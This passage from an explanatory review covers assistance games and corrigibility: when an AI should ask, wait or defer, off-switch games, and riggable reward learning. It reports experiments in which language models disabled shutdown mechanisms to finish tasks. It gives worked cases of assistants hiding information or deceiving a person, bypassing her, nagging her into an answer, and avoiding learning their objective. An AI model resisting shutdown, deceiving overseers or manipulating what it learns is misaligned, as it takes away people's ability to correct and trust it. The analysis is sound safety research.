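Option value also depends on whether the assistant can undo the act. Suppose it could put the box in storage today. This is worth 10 if Alice wants the letters gone, the same as shredding them, and −3 if she wants them back, because of the trouble it causes her. The expected value of storage is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 8.7, which is higher than that of waiting. The assistant therefore no longer has a reason to delay, even though it is just as uncertain about what Alice wants.

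The restaurant kitchen that put off committing to a menu faced a similar problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls this type of problem a *delayed specification assistance game*.

Calculating option value exactly is expensive, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a shortcut. They define the impact of an action as the expected loss in what the agent could still achieve, compared with doing nothing for a step:

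Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q(s, nothing) − Q(s, a), 0)]

Q is the total reward the agent can get under one candidate reward function after taking the action, and the expectation runs over the candidates. The agent subtracts λ times the impact when it chooses its next action. Earlier methods built the penalty into the reward function, which discouraged any plan with a large effect. The new rule lets the agent begin such a plan and pause when the next step would close off an option.

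Shredding the letters loses nothing if Alice wants them gone and 50 if she doesn't, so its impact is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The agent shreds them if 4 − 5λ is more than 3.1, which means λ is below 0.18. This is the same threshold as before with λ in place of p, so the penalty is exactly right here if the designer sets λ to the probability that Alice will answer in time. Picking λ by trial and error therefore amounts to guessing how soon people will reply.

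### Reducing uncertainty or improving the decision

Many systems instead choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to lower the entropy of its credences. In information theory, *entropy* measures uncertainty and is defined as H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), where b(θ) is the agent's credence in candidate θ. It is zero when the agent is certain and largest when all candidates are equally likely. Expected information gain does not depend on what the agent will do with the answer.

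Suppose a robot is about to bake a cake and could ask one of three questions, about wall colour, cake flavour or nut allergies. It will paint the kitchen walls next month and thinks four colours are equally likely to be the right one. It thinks lemon and chocolate are equally likely to be the right flavour, and the right flavour is worth 1 more than the wrong one. It has credence 0.02 that a guest is allergic to nuts. Adding nuts is worth 1 if nobody is allergic and −100 if someone is.

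| Question | Expected information gain | Value for the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour for the walls? | 2 bits | 0 |
| Lemon or chocolate? | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Is anyone allergic to nuts? | 0.14 bits | 0.98 |

The two standards rank the questions in opposite orders. The robot should leave the nuts out unless it asks about the allergy, and asking lets it add them in the 98% of cases where they are safe, for a gain of 1 each time. If a question takes time and attention worth 0.6 to the person, the allergy question is the only one of the three worth asking tonight.

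Information gain is the value of information for an agent that cares only about being sure. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* by replacing the task reward with log b(θ), the logarithm of the agent's credence in the right candidate. The agent's expected reward is then the negative entropy of its beliefs, so the value of a question is its expected information gain.

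Information gain can still work well if the agent is uncertain only about things that matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot estimates from the demonstrations which features the person taught poorly, and a language model estimates which are irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter, and starts afresh on the poorly taught ones. When it picks pairs of movements for the person to compare, the pairs with the highest information gain now differ mainly in the poorly taught features.

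In simulation, Merker and colleagues' robot achieved on average 13.0% more reward after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten, than one that took the demonstrations at face value. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two poorly taught features. In a study with 12 people, the new starting credences and telling participants which feature to focus on each improved what the robot learned, and the two reinforced each other. The robot in this study had perfect information about which features had gone wrong, which it would normally have to estimate.

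Asking people to focus on one feature also had a drawback. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the robot's performance improved at first but declined as it asked more such questions. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature, but not how they would trade it off against the others. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves. The robot should ask broader questions once it knows how the person feels about the feature, but Merker and colleagues leave this to future work.

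### Language models that estimate the value of a question

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that applies the value of information to requests in ordinary language. In their question-answering tests, a language model first lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates how the user would answer under each meaning, updates the probability of each meaning, and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts without asking.

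REVOIR was tested on ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new ones. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, but it asked about one-eleventh as many questions.

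The second test used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual queries. With a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored at best 0.553 out of 1 for correctness and asked 5.6 questions per query. A version that maximized information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. The differences in score are small, but the test leaves little room for larger ones, since even a model that paraphrased the reference answer scored only about 0.62.

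A clearer difference appeared when users could correct the assistant's wrong answers. Suppose the assistant has credence c in its best interpretation, and a correction would tell it everything a question would. Asking first always requires one answer from the user, while acting first requires a correction only with probability 1 − c. If c is 0.7, acting first is better unless a correction is more than about three times as burdensome as an answer. With corrections allowed, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, fewer than the other methods, and was about as accurate as before. An irreversible act is like one that is enormously burdensome to correct, so here too the assistant should ask or wait before acting.

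Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its accuracy did not improve steadily with more effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. They tested only small, inexpensive reasoning models, so stronger ones may do better.

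REVOIR estimates the value of only the next question, so it would never start on a pair of questions that are useful only together, like the foundation head's two weak verdicts. Language models simulated the users in both tests. In the question-answering test, REVOIR's model of the user was different from the model that played the user. REVOIR still did well with a simulated user who paid little attention, but real people may be harder to predict.

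Good's theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best action after getting the answer, but a language model only drafts a few responses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and each draft has an even chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible response. The expected shortfall is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ᴷ for K drafts, which is 0.525 for one draft and about 0.08 for five. An answer that could improve the best response by 0.1 is therefore sure to be useful to an assistant that writes five drafts, but not to one that writes a single draft.

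### Learning by watching in Minecraft

Some assistants learn what they need without asking anything in words. Laidlaw and colleagues made one that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person knows which house she wants, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what she does with them. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Every correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and every incorrect one subtracts 1. The expected reward for placing a block is 2c − 1, where c is the assistant's credence that the block belongs there, so the assistant should not place it if c is below 1/2.

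Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the rewards its actions bring. It barely helped, probably because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a reward that also depended on what the person did. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards of possible moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan ahead. They tested the assistants on houses they had not seen in training, with a computer model of a human player:

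| Assistant | Share of house completed | Actions by the player | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the player completed more of the house with about 20% fewer actions. In a separate study with real people, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human player.

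The assistant's behaviour fits the theory well. It waits while the person outlines the foundation. It then digs the foundation out, which requires little knowledge of the finished house. When it builds a wall one block too high and she removes one of the extra blocks, it removes the rest. Her single action corrects the mistake and shows the assistant how high she wants the wall, without either of them having to say anything. But mistakes in Minecraft are easy to undo, so these results are little evidence of how well such an assistant would wait before an irreversible act.

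### How well can the two players learn to cooperate?

AssistanceZero learned from a fixed model of the player. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who must learn to understand each other from scratch. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant responds to her action without seeing the preference, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant observes the reward, unlike the robot in the original game. The preferences can change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins.

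They compare the players' total reward with that of the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that best total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4). If the players begin with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, it shrinks as 1/√T, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

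The 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a good set of conventions. The assistant needs one response for each thing the person might do, and she picks the action that gets her the response she wants. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Each new convention adds less as more are in place, and for problems with this structure efficient algorithms can guarantee 63% of the best solution's value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable.

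This limit applies to worst-case guarantees, and particular assistants may do much better. But the positive result requires a lot of the person, who has to run an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, while the assistant keeps adapting to her. The guarantee also excludes preferences that change in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences do change this way, which is a serious restriction for an assistant whose help might change what someone wants.

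### Can an assistant help by hiding information?

In the cases so far, the person has had information that the assistant lacks. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals could ever have a reason to hide information from her when each of the two sees something the other doesn't. Good's theorem might seem to rule this out.

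In one of their examples, a programmer wants to install some software and looks at a list of the available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions will work on her machine, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. If only one of four available versions works and the assistant leaves the list alone, her chance of picking the right one is 1/4. If it removes the three that don't work, she is certain to pick the right one, so the assistant's best policy is to hide available versions from her.

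Removing entries, as a single act, gives her less information, because someone with the full list could always cross some of them out. But a policy of removing exactly the versions that won't work shows her which ones will, information the full list didn't contain. Emmons and colleagues restate the classic result in terms of policies, proving that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole, as understood by the person, never gives her less information than an equivalent alternative would. The corresponding claim about single acts is false in general, but it holds if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can freely tell her everything it knows.

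The result assumes that the person responds optimally, and Emmons and colleagues show how it fails when she doesn't. Suppose she can read either a long manual or a short summary before choosing between two settings. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual reveals which setting is better and by how much, while the summary reveals only which is better. If she chooses by the Boltzmann model with β = 1, her expected value is about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual hurts her because, in this model, people choose less carefully when they know that little is at stake. An assistant that relied on this model would withhold the manual, and withholding it would bring her no benefit if the model were wrong about her.

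An assistant may also hide facts to learn what a person prefers. In another example, someone chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available machines are the ordinary type, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. If the assistant falsely presents one of them as a graphics machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters for later jobs. This can be the assistant's best policy if she always picks the option she likes better. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason to deceive her if the two can communicate freely, because she can then tell it what she prefers. They add that in practice communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. A designer who makes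 asking questions too slow or difficult could therefore give even a well-meaning assistant a reason to use deception instead.

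## When does uncertainty lead an assistant to defer to a person?

An assistant sometimes has to choose between carrying out a plan and giving a person the chance to stop it. An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the goal can give an assistant a reason not to disable its off switch.

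Their game is a one-decision version of an assistance game, in which the assistant tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. The assistant has one possible act, and it doesn't know the act's value to her, U. It can act without consulting her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the act and let her decide, which yields U if she allows it and 0 if she switches the assistant off.

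A fully rational person allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. If the assistant doesn't defer, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). It therefore gains this much by deferring:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is the value of information to an assistant that learns the person's decision before choosing whether to act or switch off. Her decision reveals only whether U is positive, but that is all the assistant needs to choose. If she is rational, her decision is free information, so by Good's theorem the gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

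Suppose an assistant has found a buyer for Alice's piano. Selling it is worth 40 if she wants it gone and −50 if she would miss it. The assistant has credence p = 0.6 that she wants it gone, so selling at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4. If the assistant lets her decide, she will sell only if she wants the piano gone, so the expected value is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24. The gain of 20 comes from the 40% chance that she prevents a loss of 50.

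As the assistant becomes more confident, it gains less by deferring. At p = 0.99 the gain is only 0.5. The gain is largest, about 22, at p = 5/9, where selling and dropping the plan are equally good.

A fixed-mixture agent would sell the piano without asking, because it values a sale at 4 whether or not Alice approves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about an assistant that treats the off switch as a random event. For such an assistant, deferring means that chance decides whether it acts or is switched off, so the expected value of deferring cannot exceed the value of the better of those two outcomes.

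In this model the assistant can't learn about U in any other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide alone.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not she really wants the piano gone. Compared with selling at once, deferring gains 50(1 − p)(1 − e) on average from bad sales that she prevents, and loses 40pe from good sales that she blocks. Deferring is therefore better than selling only while

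50(1 − p)(1 − e) > 40pe

If she errs 5% of the time, this holds until p reaches about 0.96. When p is very low, the assistant does better to drop the plan than to risk her approving a bad sale. Deferring is the best of the three options in these ranges:

| Alice's error rate | Credence p at which deferring is best |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any p between 0 and 1 |
| 5% | 0.06 to 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.24 to 0.83 |
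| 40% | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 50% | None |

An assistant that is certain what Alice wants gains nothing by deferring to her, and loses something if she might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general and illustrate it with an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely and the toddler cannot judge whether it is doing so, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

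They also derive a formula for an assistant whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an act worth U, and π′(U) the rate at which this probability rises with U. Let C be the event that she overrules what the assistant would have done on its own. The gain from deferring is then

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

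The term |μ| P(C) is the loss the assistant would expect if the person overruled it at random. The term σ² E[π′(U)] is the assistant's gain from her decisions depending on U. This gain grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the value of the act.

With μ = 0.25, we can compare a person who always judges U correctly with one whose estimates of U have a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5:

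| Assistant's uncertainty σ | Gain if she never errs | Gain if she errs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | −0.07 |

Her errors make little difference to the very uncertain assistant, but they are enough to make the confident one act alone.

A designer can make an assistant defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this in a version of the game in which the assistant first gets a noisy signal of a customer's preference. When the assistant treated the signal as less reliable than it was, it deferred more readily but made worse proposals. The customer did best when the assistant's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give. Exaggerated uncertainty hurt the customer more when the assistant had four or eight possible acts to choose from than when it had one, since vetoing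 a poor proposal does not give the customer a good one.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumption of normally distributed beliefs and allow different error rates for good and bad acts. They observe that a person with only two options can err only by picking the worse one, so they model a fallible person as maximizing her utility with some probability and minimizing it otherwise. The assistant's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

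Alice's reliability on good sales and her reliability on bad ones can have very different effects. Suppose p is 0.9, so that selling the piano at once is worth 31. If Alice never approves a bad sale but wrongly refuses 30% of good ones, deferring is worth 25.2, so the assistant should sell at once. If she never refuses a good sale but wrongly approves 30% of bad ones, deferring is worth 34.5, so the assistant should let her decide. If she approves every sale, the assistant has no reason to bypass her, but deferring to her doesn't prevent any bad sales.

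The five numbers are enough only if a person's error rate does not depend on the stakes, although Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of human error. Suppose a good sale is worth either 1 or 79, with equal probability, and Alice wrongly refuses half of the small ones and none of the large ones. She refuses a quarter of good sales, and good sales are worth 40 on average, so the loss calculated from the five numbers is 10 per good sale. The actual loss is 0.25, because the only good sales she refuses are worth 1. People in the Boltzmann model also err more often when less is at stake, so the five numbers would make deferring to them look worse than it is.

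### Orders and inferred preferences

In the off-switch game, the person decides whether to allow one proposed action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot an order at every step, and the robot can follow or ignore it. The robot uses her orders as evidence about her reward function. The paper defines the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the expected extra reward it achieves over a robot that follows every order.

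Suppose Alice always prefers the same kind of seat on a plane, but asks for the wrong kind 20% of the time. An assistant that initially thinks window and aisle are equally likely to be her preference should follow her first order. Each order shifts the odds by a factor of 4 (80% to 20%), so after three orders for a window seat, the odds are 64 to 1 that she prefers the window. If she then asks for an aisle seat, the odds drop to 16 to 1, and the assistant should still book the window. An assistant that always obeyed would get her the right seat 80% of the time, while one that learned her preference would eventually get it right almost every time.

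Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally when each decision is separate from the next. The best robot chooses whatever is optimal under the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by its current credences. It never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and it obeys every order only if the person is fully rational. As it learns, it comes to follow only the optimal orders. The less rational the person is, the larger the robot's eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to reach that advantage, because the person's orders are weaker evidence.

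In simulations, a person chose among ten possible actions, each described by ten features, according to the Boltzmann model. The robot's advantage rose over time as its obedience fell. The simulated people had fixed preferences, and their errors were exactly the kind built into the robot's model, so the results show what a robot can gain when its model of the person is correct.

Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which the robot's model was wrong. Robots that lacked features the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. For example, if Alice has hurt her knee and needs an aisle seat on her fourth booking, an assistant whose model leaves out injuries will mistake her sensible order for a slip. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but they still outperformed obedient robots and eventually gained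 the full advantage. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore err toward including too many.

A robot can also be wrong about how often the person errs. Milli and colleagues show that this mistake does not affect the behaviour of a robot that acts on the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable. The mistake multiplies all the weights in this estimate by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The mistake can change the behaviour of the robot that would be best if its model were correct, because that robot also weighs the orders against its initial credences.

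A robot that uses this estimate will follow the person's first order as long as some reward function within its model would make that order optimal. If it would disobey many first orders, its model is probably missing a feature. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while it checked for this, and keep obeying if it found too many such cases. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and as well when none were. They conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

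### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the assistant private information and shows that the assistant may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a program for the job, which is equally likely to be a legacy program made for version 1.0 or a modern one made for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which program it has. It can run the program, drop it, or ask her whether to run it, but it cannot tell her which kind it is. Running the program has these values:

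| Her system | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to judge an unknown program by its average value. The average is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 overall. But she then rejects legacy programs on version 1.0, where they would work, and accepts them on version 2.0, where they would fail. The assistant does better if it runs legacy programs without asking, for an average of 1, and asks only about modern ones, for an average of 2.5. This policy is worth 1.75 overall, more than any other.

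The person decides correctly given what she knows, but the assistant can see from what it knows that her answer would be wrong. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if she has all the relevant information it has, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the relevant information she has.

It might seem to follow that an assistant will defer more if the person is better informed, but Garber and colleagues give a counterexample. It has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of program:

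| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose at first that she sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. She then refuses on both 1.0 and 1.1, because a program whose version number starts with 1 has a negative value on average, and agrees on 2.0. The assistant does best by asking her every time, which is worth 1.

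If she sees the full number, she starts agreeing on version 1.1, where the average value is 0.5. This is an improvement for type B programs but a mistake for type A, where her answers now yield 1/3 on average, while running the program without asking yields 2/3. The assistant therefore does best to ask only about type B. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, so the extra information helps her, but the assistant consults her half as often.

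Both examples would turn out better still if the assistant could tell her which type of program it has. In the first, she would then always decide correctly, and asking every time would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. This guarantee does not hold if the assistant can pass on only part of what it has observed. In some games, letting it send one more message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. A designer who wants an assistant to defer should therefore have it report everything relevant it has seen, in a form the person can understand. This will often be hard if the assistant observes far more than she does.

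The person benefits when the assistant bypasses her, according to the values in the tables. Garber and colleagues warn that such numbers may leave out some of what she cares about, so an assistant that bypasses her to maximize them could still be acting against her wishes. They also do not establish how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Uncertainty learned from stated preferences

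The off-switch game takes the assistant's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives it from what the person has told the assistant. In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on that message. Here the person's message is a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The assistant uses these comparisons to estimate how much she would like each possible recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It then makes its own new recipe, keeps her usual one, or lets her choose between them.

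The results match those of the original game. If the person is rational and the assistant is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If she sometimes errs and the assistant is certain, deferring is never optimal. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against assistants that predict a person's utility with a single number and no measure of uncertainty.

They tested this advice in a longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). In 1,000 simulations, an assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons and then decided whether to defer. It never deferred when it used only its best estimate of the person's utility, but it sometimes did when it also kept track of its uncertainty. Three different methods of approximating that uncertainty led to similar decisions, so even a rough measure was much better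 than none.

In the signalling model, communication can also carry a utility penalty. If the assistant has no uncertainty, any penalty makes deferring worse than acting, even when the person is perfectly rational. If it is uncertain, it defers only when the expected gain offsets the penalty, as with any other question. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep control should not penalize an assistant for consulting them.

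### Options that a person cannot compare

In the models so far, each person has a single utility function, so they either prefer one of any two options or consider them equally good. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people often have several concerns and no fixed rate for trading one off against another. Their preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good.

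Suppose selling the piano is 3 points better than keeping it for space and 2 points worse for memories. If someone insists that Alice choose, she might put a weight w on space and 1 − w on memories, and sell if 3w − 2(1 − w) is positive, that is, if w is above 0.4. She has no settled weight, so w varies from one occasion to the next. If it is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, she will say "sell" about 84% of the time and "keep" the rest of the time.

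An assistant that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she prefers to sell and that she makes a mistake 16% of the time. In the earlier example, it would then stop deferring to her once its credence reached about 0.87, whereas it would never have a reason to stop if it considered her fully rational. Benavoli and colleagues see the same problem in training language models. Developers usually require people to pick the better of two responses, so the resulting data make people look less reliable than they are.

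Their remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, and to have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then provably never *dominated*, meaning no other option is clearly better. This guarantee is weaker than the original game's, where deferring was at least as good as any other option. If the options are incomparable, the theory doesn't determine which one to choose, so a designer would still have to decide what the assistant should do by default.

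The longer paper also proposes a reason, independent of uncertainty, to obey a shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Adding a large reward for complying would not always prevent this. If complying is worth 100 and each task is worth 1, an assistant with 101 tasks left would get more reward by resisting shutdown and finishing them. An infinite reward would avoid this problem, but the assistant could no longer rank its tasks, because every plan that complied would have the same infinite total.

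Benavoli and colleagues propose that the assistant should compare plans first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and consider how well they accomplish its tasks only when they comply equally well. No number of tasks can then outweigh compliance. They acknowledge that strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, since any trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown instruction easier to handle because its meaning and consequences are clearer. But an assistant that followed this rule strictly would still have to give up any amount of useful work if doing so made it even very slightly more likely to receive the instruction.

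## Can an agent steer what it learns about its own objective?

When an assistant asks Alice whether to sell her piano, her answer is useful because it is evidence of whether she would miss the piano, which the assistant can't change. The value of asking, waiting and deferring depends on this condition, and a designer can break it without noticing.

Suppose the designer tells the assistant that the right reward function is whichever one Alice ends up endorsing. As before, a sale is worth 40 if she wants the piano gone and −50 if she would miss it, and the assistant has credence 0.6 that she wants it gone. Asking her neutrally is worth 24. Nagging her until she says yes lowers the reward by 1, but under this rule the sale is then worth 40 and the plan is worth 39, so the assistant should nag her.

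Now suppose the designer has the assistant treat her words as evidence of what she wanted all along. With enough nagging, she would say yes whatever she wanted, so by Bayes' rule her answer leaves the assistant's credence at 0.6. Nagging her and then selling is worth only 4 − 1 = 3, and the assistant does better by asking neutrally.

Both assistants plan as learning agents, but they differ in P(i | h), the rule that turns a course of events into credences. The assistant that asks in a neutral way derives this rule from beliefs about a fixed fact. The designer of the assistant that nags stipulated the rule.

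### One rule, three sets of beliefs

Armstrong and colleagues analyse this problem with a simpler version of their robot that could ask its parents about a career. A child asks either its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its reward function for good. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banking reward gets 10 and a child who adopts the medical reward gets 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what it believes about the answers:

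| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

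A learning process is *riggable* if its expected result depends on what the learner does. For example, a child who asks a parent which career to pursue, and already knows that the parents would give different answers and what each would say, can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. A process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the learner follows from then on.

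An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stronger condition, that it only uncovers facts the learner cannot change. Let μ stand for an environment, which specifies what the agent would observe after any action. Here it specifies what each parent would say if asked. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) links environments to reward functions, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

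where the sum runs over the environments. The agent's actions then affect only what it finds out about its environment. If the parents agree, the rule assigns banking to the world where both would say "banker" and medicine to the world where both would say "doctor", and asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

If the parents answer independently, no such rule exists. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child in that world who asks its mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, while a child who asks its father becomes certain of medicine. The rule would therefore have to assign both careers to the same world. The right career there is settled only when the child chooses whom to ask.

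Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the expected credence after a Bayesian update equals the credence before it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the expected reward function then forms a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. To be unriggable, any learning rule must meet this requirement, even one that a designer writes down without using Bayes' rule.

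### Answers the agent can foresee

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had earlier shown that, without this requirement, an agent may avoid learning which utility function is right. In its example, an agent gives equal credence to two utility functions, one of which counts cakes baked while the other counts people killed. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which function is right. Suppose it has worked out that the answer would be "cake", but its rule changes its credences only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 1/2 and causing three deaths has an expected utility of 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, it would have given up some utility to ask.

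A Bayesian agent would have become certain of "cake" as soon as it could foresee the answer. Armstrong calls the missing requirement "conservation of expected ethics". He compares it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that someone who knows what her future probabilities will be should adopt them now. This agent refuses information only because its learning rule is faulty, though risk aversion can make refusing information rational in other cases.

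It can be hard to tell which learning rules are faulty. The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The agent could immediately ask a guard at random and adopt the answer. This will often give the wrong result, but it is a proper learning process, because the answer depends on a fact that the agent does not affect. Waiting until the agent is certain which guard is honest, and then adopting that guard's answer, looks more careful but is riggable. An agent that is nearly sure the honest guard will say "cake" can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the time to get control of the guard.

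### What the trained robots did

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on their grid of twelve squares. The father stands one square west of the robot's starting point and the mother two squares east. The money is one step north and the stethoscope one step south. The standard robot adopts the answer of the first parent it asks and stays evenly split if it asks neither. For comparison, they stipulated that the mother is the right authority, and trained a second robot whose reward function is the one she would state if it went straight to her:

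| What the parents would say | Standard robot's best plan | Value by its own rule | Value by the mother's answer | Comparison robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
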